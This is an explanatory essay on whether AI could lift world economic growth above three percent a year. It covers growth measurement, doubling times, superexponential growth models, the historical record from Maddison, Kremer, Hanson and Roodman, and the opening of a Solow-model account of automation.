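# Could AI raise the long-run growth rate of the world economy above three percent, and what would shorter doubling times mean?

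## Growth rates, doubling times, and becoming richer versus growing faster

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. World output has grown by about three percent a year for decades, a pace that doubles it roughly every 23 years. Growth in the richest countries has been slower and remarkably steady. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, estimates that output per person there has risen by about 2 percent a year since 1900.

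Some people who build artificial intelligence expect it to break this pattern. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several of their predictions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, speaks of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent or more. Many economists who study growth expect AI to add at most one or two percentage points. The two groups disagree partly about AI and partly about economics, but also partly because people use the same words for different quantities. A growth forecast might refer to one country in one exceptional year or to the whole world over a generation.

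### What a growth rate measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Only final products are included so that the flour in a loaf of bread isn't counted twice. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes. If the money value of output rises by 5 percent while prices rise by 2 percent, real GDP has grown by about 2.9 percent. When economists refer to growth without qualification, they nearly always mean growth in real GDP.

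Real GDP per person, which is real GDP divided by population, is a better guide to how well people live than total GDP. Growth in total output is roughly growth in output per person plus population growth. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published with its April outlook, shows that total output in low-income developing countries grew by 4.8 percent in 2025, but output per person grew by only 2.5 percent.

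Adding up countries' output raises a further problem, because each country measures it in its own currency. Economists can convert everything into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing-power parity, the exchange rate at which a sum of money would buy the same goods in both countries. In *Purchasing Power Parity*, Callen (2018) gives the example of a hamburger that costs £2 in London and $4 in New York, which implies a rate of two dollars to the pound, regardless of the market rate. Haircuts, rents and other things that aren't traded across borders tend to be cheaper in poorer countries, so a dollar buys more there, and purchasing-power parity gives those countries more weight in the world total than market exchange rates do.

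Because poorer countries have been growing faster, the world growth rate depends on how countries are weighted. Suppose a rich region grows by 2 percent and a poor one by 5 percent. If the poor region makes up 30 percent of output at market exchange rates and half at purchasing-power parity, average growth is 2.9 percent on the first measure and 3.5 percent on the second, though only the weights differ. The IMF publishes both measures. Its April tables put 2025 growth at 3.4 percent at purchasing-power parity, on world output of $210 trillion, and at 2.9 percent at market exchange rates, on output of $118 trillion. Over 2008–17 the averages were 3.3 and 2.4 percent, which correspond to doubling times of 21 and 29 years. "About three percent" is therefore a fair summary of the world rate, but a forecast of 3.5 percent is hard to interpret unless the forecaster states the weights. The IMF's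 headline number uses purchasing-power parity, according to the method notes for its *World Economic Outlook (WEO)*. So does its October forecast of 3.1 percent for 2026, reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

Davidson notes that many economists split world growth into growth of output per person at the frontier (the countries with the most advanced technology), catch-up by poorer countries, and population growth. Only frontier growth depends on inventing things that nobody has yet. A poor country can grow very fast for a time by adopting what others already use. Faster catch-up could therefore raise the world growth rate by a percentage point even if frontier technology advanced no faster than before.

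Economists also ask how much growth comes from adding workers and machines and how much from using them better. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In the usual formula, output equals A × K^α × L^(1−α), where A is TFP, K is capital, L is labour and α is the weight on capital. Output growth then equals TFP growth plus α times capital growth plus (1−α) times labour growth. If α is 0.4, capital grows by 3 percent and labour grows by 1 percent, the inputs account for 1.8 percentage points of growth. If output grew by 3 percent, TFP growth must be the remaining 1.2 points.

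Nobody observes A directly, so Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) describes TFP as a "residual catch-all" that mixes new technology with better institutions. A forecast of TFP also differs from a forecast of GDP, because part of the extra output from higher TFP goes into new machines, which raise output again. With α at 0.4 and a constant saving rate, a 1 percent rise in TFP eventually raises GDP by about 1.7 percent.

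Finally, percent and percentage points measure different things. A growth rate that goes from 3 to 4 percent a year has risen by one percentage point (a "point", for short), or by 33 percent. "AI will raise growth by 30 percent" should mean that growth goes from 3 to 3.9 percent a year, but a careless reader may take it to mean growth of 30 percent a year or a 30 percent rise in output.

### Doubling times

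An economy that grows at a constant rate g multiplies its output by (1 + g) every year, so after T years output is (1 + g)^T times its starting size. To find the doubling time, set this equal to 2 and take logarithms:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

An economy growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 3 percent, that is 0.6931 divided by 0.02956, or 23.4 years. For small g, ln(1 + g) is very nearly g, and ln 2 is about 0.7, so dividing 70 by the growth rate in percent gives the approximate doubling time. This rule of 70 works well at ordinary rates (70/3 is 23.3) but becomes less accurate as growth speeds up. At 30 percent it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6, and at 100 percent it gives 0.7 years instead of 1.

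| Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Size after 10 years | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.7 | 1.10 × | 1.16 × | 1.35 × |
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.22 × | 1.35 × | 1.81 × |
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.34 × | 1.56 × | 2.43 × |
| 5% | 14.2 | 1.63 × | 2.08 × | 4.32 × |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.59 × | 4.18 × | 17.4 × |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.05 × | 8.14 × | 66.2 × |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 × | 51.2 × | 2,620 × |
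| 100% | 1.0 | 1,024 × | 32,768 × | about 1.07 billion × |

The last column grows much faster than the first. Going from 3 to 15 percent multiplies the growth rate by five, but after thirty years the economy is 27 times as large as it would have been at 3 percent. An extra percentage point also shortens the doubling time more when growth is slow. Going from 1 to 2 percent halves it, from 70 years to 35, while going from 30 to 31 percent shortens it by less than a month.

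An economy growing at 3 percent a year becomes 19 times larger in a century. The same expansion takes 31 years at 10 percent and 11 years at 30 percent. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, imagines an economy growing at 20 percent a year, in which children grow up to be about 500 times richer than their parents. The 500-fold figure is right if the generations are 34 years apart and population stays roughly constant.

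### Richer once, or growing faster for good

Suppose AI makes existing work cheaper across the economy, raising output by 30 percent over the ten years firms take to adopt it. Spread evenly, the gain adds about 2.7 percentage points to growth each year (1.027^10 ≈ 1.3), so an economy that would have grown at 3 percent grows at about 5.7 percent for a decade. Once every firm has adopted the technology, growth returns to 3 percent. Output stays permanently 30 percent above its old path, which economists call a level effect.

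A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate. If growth rises to the same 5.7 percent and stays there, the economy after thirty years is 5.3 times its original size, compared with 3.2 times with the level effect and 2.4 times with neither. Even a small growth effect eventually overtakes a level effect. One extra percentage point of growth, sustained permanently, overtakes the one-time gain of 30 percent after about 27 years.

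For the first ten years, however, the two paths are identical. A statistician who sees growth of 5.7 percent in year eight cannot tell from that number alone whether the economy is moving to a higher level or will keep growing faster. That depends on whether the source of the gains will run out. If a tool only makes today's tasks cheaper, the gains end once it has been applied to all of them. If it also speeds up the discovery of further tools, the gains may continue.

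Some forecasts combine both. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay predicts that AI will spread through the economy in a series of S-shaped waves, which together produce a temporary spurt and then a steady growth rate somewhat higher than the old one. The peak growth rate and the final rate are separate predictions, so evidence for a high peak is not necessarily evidence for a high final rate.

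Guyana shows how large a level effect can be. It began pumping offshore oil at the end of 2019. According to the IMF's tables, its real GDP grew by 43.5, 20.1, 63.3, 33.8 and 43.8 percent in the years 2020 to 2024, reaching 5.4 times its 2019 level. The IMF projects growth of 1.1 percent for 2031. If that projection is right, oil will have made the economy several times larger without raising its long-run growth rate.

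### When the growth rate itself keeps rising

Growth at a constant rate is exponential, so each doubling takes as long as the last. In superexponential growth, the rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In a mild case, growth might start at 3 percent in the first year and rise by three percentage points a year, reaching 30 percent in the tenth. Output would end the decade at about 4.5 times its starting level, compared with 1.34 times at a steady 3 percent and 13.8 times at a steady 30 percent. The first doubling would take more than six years and the second about three.

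This climb stops at 30 percent because the example says so. A standard equation describes a climb that feeds on itself:

dX/dt = gX^p

Here X is output as a multiple of its present size, so X is 1 today, and g is today's growth rate. The exponent p determines how the yearly addition to output depends on the current level of output. Dividing both sides by X gives the growth rate at any moment, gX^(p−1). If p is 1, the growth rate stays at g, and growth is exponential. If p is less than 1, the rate falls as the economy expands. If p is greater than 1, a doubling of output more than doubles the yearly addition, and the rate rises without limit.

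For p above 1 the solution is

X(t) = [1 − (p − 1)gt]^(−1/(p−1))

The expression in square brackets shrinks over time and reaches zero at t* = 1/((p − 1)g), when X becomes infinite. With g at 0.03 and p at 2, this happens after 33.3 years. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3, and the next 4.2. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into the 33.3 years. The date is very sensitive to p. With the same g, t* is 67 years when p is 1.5 and 333 years when p is 1.1.

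An infinite economy is impossible, so t* is not a credible forecast. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the same equation as a model of AI systems that improve AI systems. He takes the blow-up date as a sign that the model must fail before then, when some force it neglects takes over. The equation may still describe the path well for a while, much as an exponential describes the early spread of an epidemic that later runs out of people to infect. Davidson mentions a power-law curve for world output since 10,000 BCE that reaches infinity by 2047. That curve could be useful only for years well before 2047.

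Ord also shows that growth can be superexponential without a blow-up date. With a general function f(X) in place of gX^p, the time needed to grow from today's level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(X), and a blow-up requires this integral to be finite. For f(X) = X log X, it is infinite. Output then grows as a double exponential, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. This case never appears in the family gX^p, so people who work only with that family tend to assume that a rising growth rate must end in a singularity.

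Ord's other objection is that the differential equation assumes instantaneous feedback, whereas real feedback happens in steps: someone designs a better system, builds it, and only then uses it to design the next. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many steps fit into any finite period. Each step adds a finite amount, so no blow-up can occur, however large those amounts become, though growth may still be superexponential. For a whole economy, the equivalent of the generation time is the time it takes to turn output into new machines and get them producing.

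The phrase "explosive growth" has two meanings in the literature. Davidson uses it for growth of world output above 30 percent a year, or about ten times the present rate. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, uses the same figure as the "strict bar" in *AI and explosive growth redux*, its discussion of simulated growth paths. Other economists mean a growth rate that rises forever and output that becomes infinite in finite time. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes one of them, Steven Bond-Smith, using "explosive" in this sense.

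Neither meaning of "explosive" implies the other. An economy growing at a constant 30 percent a year would pass the threshold, but its growth would only be exponential. With p at 1.1, growth would be superexponential from the start but would take 300 years to rise from 3 percent to 30 percent. It is clearer to use "explosive" for growth of 30 percent a year or more and "superexponential" for a rising growth rate.

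A third, looser use appears in a bet between the economist Benjamin Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and others. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reproduces the terms, under which the "explosive" side wins if real GDP per person in the United States grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Such growth would be astonishing, but the bet concerns only one country and requires that growth only once.

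### Starting from levels

Growth rates are hard to judge intuitively, and ten percent a year can sound only somewhat faster than three. Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming M times as rich over n years requires annual growth of M^(1/n) − 1. For people to be twice as rich in fifteen years, growth must average 4.7 percent a year. For them to be ten times as rich, it must average 16.6 percent, and another fifteen years at that rate would make them one hundred times as rich as at the start. Moll and Imas doubt that growth will reach double digits within 10 to 15 years, since slow sectors hold back fast ones.

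A forecaster who sticks to the same level and date after years of slow growth is implicitly predicting faster growth in the years that remain. Suppose someone expects a tenfold rise in fifteen years, but growth stays at 3 percent for the first five. Growth must then average 24 percent over the remaining ten years. If it stays at 3 percent for ten years, it must average 49 percent over the last five.

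Moll and Imas cite a widely shared post in which Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year, but it could also mean two doublings over the decade, which would require growth of 15 percent a year, or three, which would require 23 percent. The economy in 2040 would be four times its 2030 size after two doublings, eight times after three, and about a thousand times if it grew 100 percent a year.

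Picturing the level of output that a forecast implies cannot show that the forecast is wrong. A tenfold rise in output seems outlandish over fifteen years, but 3 percent growth produces the same rise in 78 years, and few people find that outlandish. Picturing it does show how much would have to change. Ten times today's output means ten times the present total of housing, medical care, transport, food, software and everything else, weighted by price. Some of these might hardly grow, but others would then have to grow more than tenfold. Supplies of energy and materials would also have to keep pace, except to the extent that people learned to get more value from each unit.

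### The question

Can AI raise the growth of world real GDP above three percent a year and keep it there for decades through progress across the whole economy?

A rise in the world's long-run growth rate requires more than one good year or one fast-growing country. According to the IMF, world output fell by 2.7 percent in 2020 and rose by 6.7 percent in 2021, for an average of only 1.9 percent a year. The parties to the 15 percent bet guarded against such rebounds by measuring growth from the previous peak. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so if it grew by 15 percent while everyone else grew by 3 percent, the world would grow by about 6 percent.

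An industry's contribution to economic growth is its share of output times its own growth rate, so an industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy and grows by 50 percent in a year adds only one percentage point to overall growth. If half the economy kept growing at 3 percent a year, the other half would have to grow at 27 percent for the whole economy to grow at 15 percent.

No positive growth rate can last forever. Three percent a year for a thousand years would multiply output about seven trillion times. A "lasting" rise in growth is therefore one that continues after firms have finished adopting the technology that caused it, for long enough for output to double several times at the new rate. A sufficiently large level effect can come close to this in practice. If AI made the world a hundred times richer over thirty years and then brought no further gains, growth would average nearly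 17 percent a year over that period before returning to the old rate.

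## Three percent in the historical record, and the accelerations before it

The world economy has grown about three percent a year over the past four or five decades. It grew well above that rate in the thirty years after 1950, and at around a tenth of a percent a year before 1500. People who expect AI to change little tend to cite the recent record, while those expecting a great acceleration tend to look to the older one.

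### World growth since 1950

Most long-run growth figures go back to Angus Maddison, an economic historian who estimated the output of countries that had kept no accounts of it. The first four rows below combine his 1995 estimates of growth in world output per person, reproduced in the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, with population growth rates from DeLong's textbook chapter *The Reality of Economic Growth*. The last four rows come from the World Bank's series of world output at purchasing-power parity.

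| Period | Population growth (% a year) | Growth of output per person (% a year) | Growth of total output (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1913–1950 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1950–1980 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 1980–1992 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1990–2000 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 2000–2010 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 2010–2019 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 2019–2025 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The world economy grew by 4.4 percent a year from 1950 to 1980, a pace that doubles it in 16 years. Output per person grew by 3.5 percent a year in Asia and in Western Europe, which was rebuilding after the war. After 1980, that growth slowed to 1.7 percent in Western Europe, while output per person fell in Latin America, Africa and, most steeply, Eastern Europe. World growth dropped by 1.7 percentage points, about as much as many economists think AI might add.

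The IMF's yearly figures give average world growth of 2.6 percent for 2018–2025 at market exchange rates, against 3.0 percent at purchasing-power parity. That 0.4-point gap is less than half the gap for 2008–17, because developing economies no longer outgrow rich ones by as much. The World Bank's headline figures also use market exchange rates. Its June forecast of 2.8 percent for 2027 is 0.4 points below the 2010s average of 3.2 percent, according to The Star's *World Bank lowers 2026 global growth forecast to 2.5 pct* (2026). The IMF's average for 2008–17 at market exchange rates is only 2.4 percent, mostly because the 2010s leave out the slump of 2009 and include the rebound from it.

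World output rarely shrinks. At market exchange rates, output per person fell in 1975, 1982, 1991, 2009 and 2020, but total output fell only in 2009 and 2020. At purchasing-power parity, total output was roughly flat in 2009 because China and India kept growing through the financial crisis. The pandemic year of 2020 was worse on both measures. Total output fell 2.7 percent at purchasing-power parity and 3.0 percent at market exchange rates.

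Slumps explain only part of the recent weakness, because the world economy's potential growth, the fastest rate it can sustain without pushing up inflation, has also fallen. In a June analysis, the World Bank (2026) estimates that it was 3.6 percent a year in the 2000s and 2.8 percent in the 2010s, and projects about 2.2 percent for the 2020s. In January the World Bank (2026) had already warned that this decade was on track to be the weakest for world growth since the 1960s. Lichtenberg (2026), in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*, reported that by June war in the Middle East had raised oil prices and the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, was writing of a "lost decade".

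The IMF was less gloomy in October 2026, partly because it gives developing countries more weight. It put growth at 3.5 percent in 2025 and forecast 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, according to an Associated Press report carried by BNN Bloomberg. All three figures are below the IMF's 2000–2019 average of 3.7 percent, as reported in NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* (2026). Growth is also concentrated in a few countries, with 32 economies accounting for 95 percent of it, compared with 54 in the April report. Spending on AI is supporting the 2026 figure, but the IMF's longer-term projections, last published in April, show no acceleration. They put world growth in 2031 at 3.1 percent, or 2.4 percent at market exchange rates.

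### Fewer new people, more output from each

Total growth has been steadier than either population growth or growth in output per person. Population growth has halved since the third quarter of the twentieth century, while output per person has grown faster since 2000 than in the 1980s and 1990s. If output per person had kept growing at its 1980–1992 rate of 1.1 percent, total growth in 2019–2025 would have been 2.0 percent instead of 2.9 percent.

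The improvement came largely from Asia, where output per person had kept growing at 3.6 percent a year in 1980–1992 while it fell on three other continents. China's total output grew by 8.3 percent a year in 2008–17 and India's by 6.7 percent. The improvement did not come from advanced economies, where, in the IMF's figures, output per person grew by only 0.8 percent a year in 2008–17, a period that includes the financial crisis, and by 1.6 percent in 2025.

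Catch-up also raised world growth by increasing the share of world output that comes from faster-growing developing countries. Macroscan's *A Long View of Global GDP Growth* (2008) reproduces Maddison's estimates of these shares at purchasing-power parity. Developing countries produced 30 percent of world output in 1950, 36 percent in 1973 and 49 percent in 1998. Adding Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, which the IMF now mostly counts among emerging economies, raises the 1950 share to 43 percent, compared with about 60 percent today. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4 percent in 2025 and advanced ones by 1.9 percent. If each group had still had its 1950 share of output, world growth would have been about 3.0 percent instead of 3.4.

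Catch-up is now slowing. Average growth in developing economies fell from 5.9 percent in the 2000s to 5.1 percent in the 2010s and 3.7 percent in the 2020s, according to the foreword to the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2025). The IMF expects China to grow by 3.3 percent in 2031. China produces about a fifth of world output at purchasing-power parity, so a slowdown from 8.3 to 3.3 percent lowers world growth by about one percentage point. India is growing at 6.5 percent or more, but its economy is less than half the size of China's and would have to grow implausibly fast to make up the difference.

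Population growth will probably contribute less as well. It has fallen by about one percentage point in sixty years, and another fall of that size would bring it to zero around 2080. With population growing by 0.9 percent a year, output per person must grow by 2.1 percent for total output to grow by three percent. With population growth of 0.5 percent, output per person must grow by 2.5 percent, which equals the record of 1950–1980. With a constant population it must grow by 3.0 percent, and with a population that shrinks by 0.3 percent a year it must grow by 3.3 percent, well above any rate in the table.

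A forecast of three percent growth for the second half of this century therefore already implies unusually fast growth in output per person. Because growth without AI would be falling, AI could raise the world rate above what it would otherwise have been and still leave it at three percent or lower. Measuring AI's effect will require comparing actual growth with that baseline, which nobody can observe.

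### Two percent a year in the United States

Catch-up growth ends when a country reaches the frontier, and economists usually treat the United States as the frontier. Output per person there has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, a rate that makes people nearly twenty times richer over 150 years. Davidson finds that the Great Depression is the only real departure from this trend on a logarithmic graph, where constant growth appears as a straight line.

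Factories and homes got electricity in that time, and later computers and the internet, but none of these visibly changed the growth rate for good. Small changes would be hard to detect, however. If yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a twenty-year average has a standard error of about 0.45 points. A technology that added half a point a year for two decades, leaving Americans 10 percent richer, could easily go unnoticed. The record does rule out a technology that doubled the growth rate for a generation.

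One reading of the straight line is that new technology does not raise the growth rate. Growth stayed at 2 percent a year through inventions that looked revolutionary at the time, and it should do the same with AI. The other reading is that growth would have faded without those inventions. Each technology raises the level of output by a large but finite amount, and the gains from steam and railways were running out as those from electricity arrived. The 2 percent is then the sum of many overlapping gains, and AI may keep it from falling to 1 percent.

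The growth in research effort is some evidence for the second reading. Davidson notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years, while the growth rate of output per person has stayed constant. If constant growth takes ever more researchers, the trend depends on rising effort offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and growth could speed up or slow down if that balance changed. The number of researchers cannot outgrow the population forever, so slower population growth would eventually slow growth in output per person, in addition to directly slowing growth in total output.

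Neither reading rules out faster growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, starts from the same 150 years and still considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, because AI, unlike earlier machines, might do every task a person can do. The record suggests that, by default, even a very good general-purpose technology should leave American growth near 2 percent, so someone who predicts more for AI has to explain how it differs from electricity.

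Growth has also been steadier in America than elsewhere. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe constant growth of output per person as a remarkably robust regularity of industrial economies. But Maddison's figures for Western Europe are 1.3 percent a year for 1870–1913, 0.9 percent for 1913–1950, 3.5 percent for 1950–1980 and 1.7 percent for 1980–1992. Wars and recovery explain much of that variation, but it still makes constant growth look less like a law.

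### Growth before 1870

Trammell and Korinek call constant growth a "recent historical anomaly" compared with a longer stretch of time. DeLong's chapter gives world population and output per person at intervals back to 5000 BCE, and the first seven rows below are the product of the two. The last two rows repeat the modern estimates.

| Period | World growth (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
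| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06 | 1,100 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.11 | 660 |
| 1–1000 | 0.06 | 1,080 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.11 | 650 |
| 1500–1800 | 0.37 | 190 |
| 1800–1900 | 1.8 | 38 |
| 1900–1950 | 2.6 | 27 |
| 1950–1980 | 4.4 | 16 |
| 1990–2025 | 3.2 | 22 |

Before 1800, nearly all of this growth came from rising population. According to *The World Economy*, the OECD Development Centre's summary of one of Maddison's books, average income rose by about 50 percent between 1000 and 1820, while population rose fourfold. Income then grew much faster. *The Maddison Project* (2024), an announcement from the Groningen Growth and Development Centre, which continues Maddison's work, reports that output per person rose by 1,271 percent from 1820 to 2020. That is nearly a fourteenfold increase, or 1.3 percent a year.

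### Kremer: people make ideas, and ideas feed people

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) offers an explanation for why growth sped up for thousands of years, combining two old ideas. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population expands until people are back at subsistence. The second is that everyone can use an idea at once, so a larger population, which has more inventors, improves everybody's technology faster.

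In a simple version of the model, output is A × L^α, where A is technology, L is population, and α is below one because more workers have to share the same land. Output per person is then A × L^(α−1). If people multiply until this equals the subsistence income y, population settles at

L = (A / y)^(1/(1−α))

so population grows at 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology. Now suppose that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something. The growth rate of technology is then cL for some constant c, and population growth becomes

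growth rate of L = cL / (1−α)

The growth rate is proportional to population, so dX/dt = gX^p with p = 2. Growth is therefore superexponential and reaches infinity at a finite date.

DeLong's figures allow a rough check of Kremer's rule that population growth rises in proportion to population. Between 1500 and 1800, the world had an average of some 630 million people, and the population grew by about a quarter of a percent a year. Between 1900 and 1950, it averaged about 2 billion and grew by 0.9 percent a year. Population was about three times larger and grew about three and a half times as fast, which is close to what the rule predicts. The rule fails after that. Today's population of 8 billion would imply growth of about 3.5 percent a year, but the actual rate is below one percent.

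Kremer also compared several populations that rising seas had cut off from one another when the ice sheets melted. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger landmasses should have ended up with better technology and more people per square kilometre. By about 1500 the ranking was as predicted: Eurasia and Africa first, then the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and finally Flinders Island, the smallest, where the inhabitants had died out. Five cases are few, and Eurasia had other advantages, such as more plants and animals suitable for farming, but the test does not rely on growth rates or guesses about ancient incomes.

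### Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's curve

Kremer's model implies a smooth acceleration. Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), fitted the same kind of data with a few long periods of constant growth and fast transitions between them. In his preferred fit, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy every 909 years, and the industrial economy every 6.3 years. Each transition made growth well over a hundred times faster. If another transition brought a similar speed-up, the world economy would double in about two weeks.

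Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11.6 percent a year, and the world has never sustained anything close to that. In Hanson's fit, the present economy is still a mixture of farming and industry, on its way to the full industrial rate. That was a bold extrapolation in 2000, and it looks worse now because the world has since grown by a little over three percent a year, most slowly at the end of the period. Without that extrapolation, the jump from farming to industry shrinks to a factor of about forty, and "two weeks" becomes something like half a year.

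David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a version of gX^p to world output since 10,000 BCE and adds random shocks, so that the model generates a range of possible histories. Its central path is a smooth curve that reaches infinity by 2047. Such a curve is attractive because it accounts for twelve thousand years with very few parameters. In Roodman's data, according to Davidson, world growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the next took five hundred. Extrapolating this pattern gives 30 percent growth within decades.

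The fit is poorest in the recent past, however. On a curve of this family, the growth rate in year t is k/(t* − t), where t* is the blow-up date and k is 1/(p − 1). Setting t* to 2047 and growth in 1400 to 0.3 percent gives a k of 1.94. The curve then closely matches growth in 5000 BCE, at 0.028 percent. But it gives about 2.4 percent for 1965, when actual growth was around five percent, and 8.8 percent for 2025, when it was 3.5 percent. Output ran ahead of the curve in the middle of the twentieth century but has since grown more slowly than the curve predicts.

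In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the same sort of function to world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. *Doomsday* was partly meant to provoke, but its curve fitted the data well, and population ran slightly ahead of it for some years before birth rates fell.

### Objections and replies

Much of the ancient data is guesswork. Maddison (2003) writes in *The World Economy* that evidence for the centuries before 1820 is more comprehensive for population than for income. In Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2024), the figures for the year 1 for countries from Belgium to Iraq all rest on a single paper about the Roman Empire. Even the population figures conflict. In the OECD Development Centre's summary of Maddison, world population grew by only a sixth in the first millennium, and income did not grow.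 DeLong estimates that population grew by more than half and income by over a fifth, which makes world growth four times as fast as on Maddison's numbers.

Because the evidence is thin, Kremer, Hanson and Roodman also did not test their ideas on independent data. A series of world output before 1820 is mostly a population series multiplied by an income near subsistence, so three good fits to it support their ideas much less than three independent confirmations would.

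The data are improving. Our World in Data reports that Maddison's original set had 158 observations for the years before 1820, whereas the 2023 version has close to 2,800. Many of these come from indirect methods that infer income from wages and the size of towns. More importantly, the broad pattern is clear even without good data. An economy that grew by one percent a year for a thousand years would become about 21,000 times larger, and no plausible error in the estimates for 500 or 1500 could hide that. If the figure for the year 1 is wrong by a factor of two, average growth from then until 1820 changes by only 0.04 percentage points. Ancient growth was certainly slow, but the data cannot establish whether it was gradually speeding up between 5000 BCE and 1500, as the smooth curve requires.

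Perhaps, then, there was only one acceleration. The Groningen centre says that pockets of growth existed before 1820 but that the world economy "only started to accelerate after that year". On this view, growth was very slow for a long time, rose once with the industrial revolution, and in the modern period has varied between 2 and 4.4 percent, with no upward trend since 1950. A smooth superexponential curve will fit this history reasonably well, since it too stays flat for a long time and then steepens, but the fit is no evidence for or against a second acceleration.

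Trammell and Korinek reply that a single acceleration shows growth rates can change, and that nobody has grounds to rule out another. This is correct, but it only answers an argument against faster growth and gives no reason to expect it.

Falling birth rates are the most serious problem with extrapolating Kremer's mechanism. Up to the nineteenth century, richer societies had more surviving children. In the demographic transition, which Davidson dates to about 1880 for the leading economies, families began to have fewer children as they became richer. Extra output no longer led to extra people, and therefore to extra inventors. This broke the loop from ideas to output to people and back to ideas, and frontier growth stopped rising within a few decades.

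Davidson takes this as support for the theory. If a feedback loop caused the acceleration, growth should have become steady once the loop broke, and it did. He adds that the loop might close again if machines could stand in for people. The broken loop also means that Roodman's curve can't be relied on as a forecast, because the process that generated most of the data stopped operating more than a century ago. If the broken loop explains the modern plateau, there is no reason to expect the old curve to continue without a new loop.

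The timing is also less neat than this account suggests. Ideas cross borders, so the population that matters for invention is arguably the world's, and its growth rate kept rising until the third quarter of the twentieth century, while American growth stayed at 2 percent. Reconciling the two requires assuming that ideas were getting harder to find about as fast as the number of people looking for them was rising. That assumption is plausible and fits the figures on researchers, but it was added after the fact.

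### What two or three accelerations can show

If Hanson is right that farming and industry were two events of the same kind, growth has accelerated this way about once every five thousand years over the past ten thousand. That gives a chance of around 2 percent for any given century. Measured in doublings of output instead of years, the next acceleration looks much closer. In Hanson's account, each earlier growth mode lasted until the economy had grown by a factor of a few hundred, or about eight doublings. World output has grown roughly 320-fold since 1800, a little over eight doublings, so by that count a new mode is due about now. Two events are too few to show which way of counting is right.

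The speed of past transitions also depends on whether it is measured in calendar years or in doublings. Annual growth took the better part of two centuries to rise from the 0.37 percent of 1500–1800 to the 4.4 percent of 1950–1980. A rise from 3 to 30 percent in a decade or two would be similar in proportion and, in calendar years, far more sudden than anything on record. Relative to the doubling time at the start, however, the earlier rise was faster, because two centuries was less than a quarter of a farming-era doubling, and a quarter of today's doubling time is under six years. Calendar years are the better measure if institutions and habits change at a pace set by human lifetimes, while doublings are better if the pace of change depends on how fast the economy itself turns over.

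Davidson thinks the recent record deserves more weight in near-term forecasts, because it is closer and its data are better, and that the long record deserves more as the horizon lengthens. On this weighting, growth to 2035 should stay close to three percent unless there is specific evidence to the contrary, while explosive growth by 2100 is possible but not the expected outcome. A firmer forecast would depend on understanding the mechanism behind growth, above all whether anything can play the role that growing populations played in the feedback loop before 1880.

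## How automation could raise the growth rate

Extra output once led to more people, and so to more inventors, until birth rates fell. An economy that could use its extra output to build machine workers could restore that link. How much faster it would grow depends on whether the machines automate factories and offices, laboratories, or both. Automating both allows much faster growth than automating either alone.

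### Machines that replace workers

Most growth theory starts from a model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. It uses the production function from the first section, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), and adds a rule for capital:

yearly change in K = sY − δK

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, sY/K − δ, so capital grows quickly only while each unit of it produces a lot.

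If technology and the workforce stay the same and α is 0.4, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 32 percent because, as Davidson explains, workers are eventually fully occupied with the machines they already run. Output per unit of capital falls as machines accumulate, and growth slows. If people save 25 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year and the capital stock is initially worth three years of output, capital grows by 3.3 percent in the first year. Growth stops when capital reaches five years of output, because all saving then goes to replacing worn-out machines. Output ends up 41 percent higher than at the start, but its long-run growth rate does not rise.

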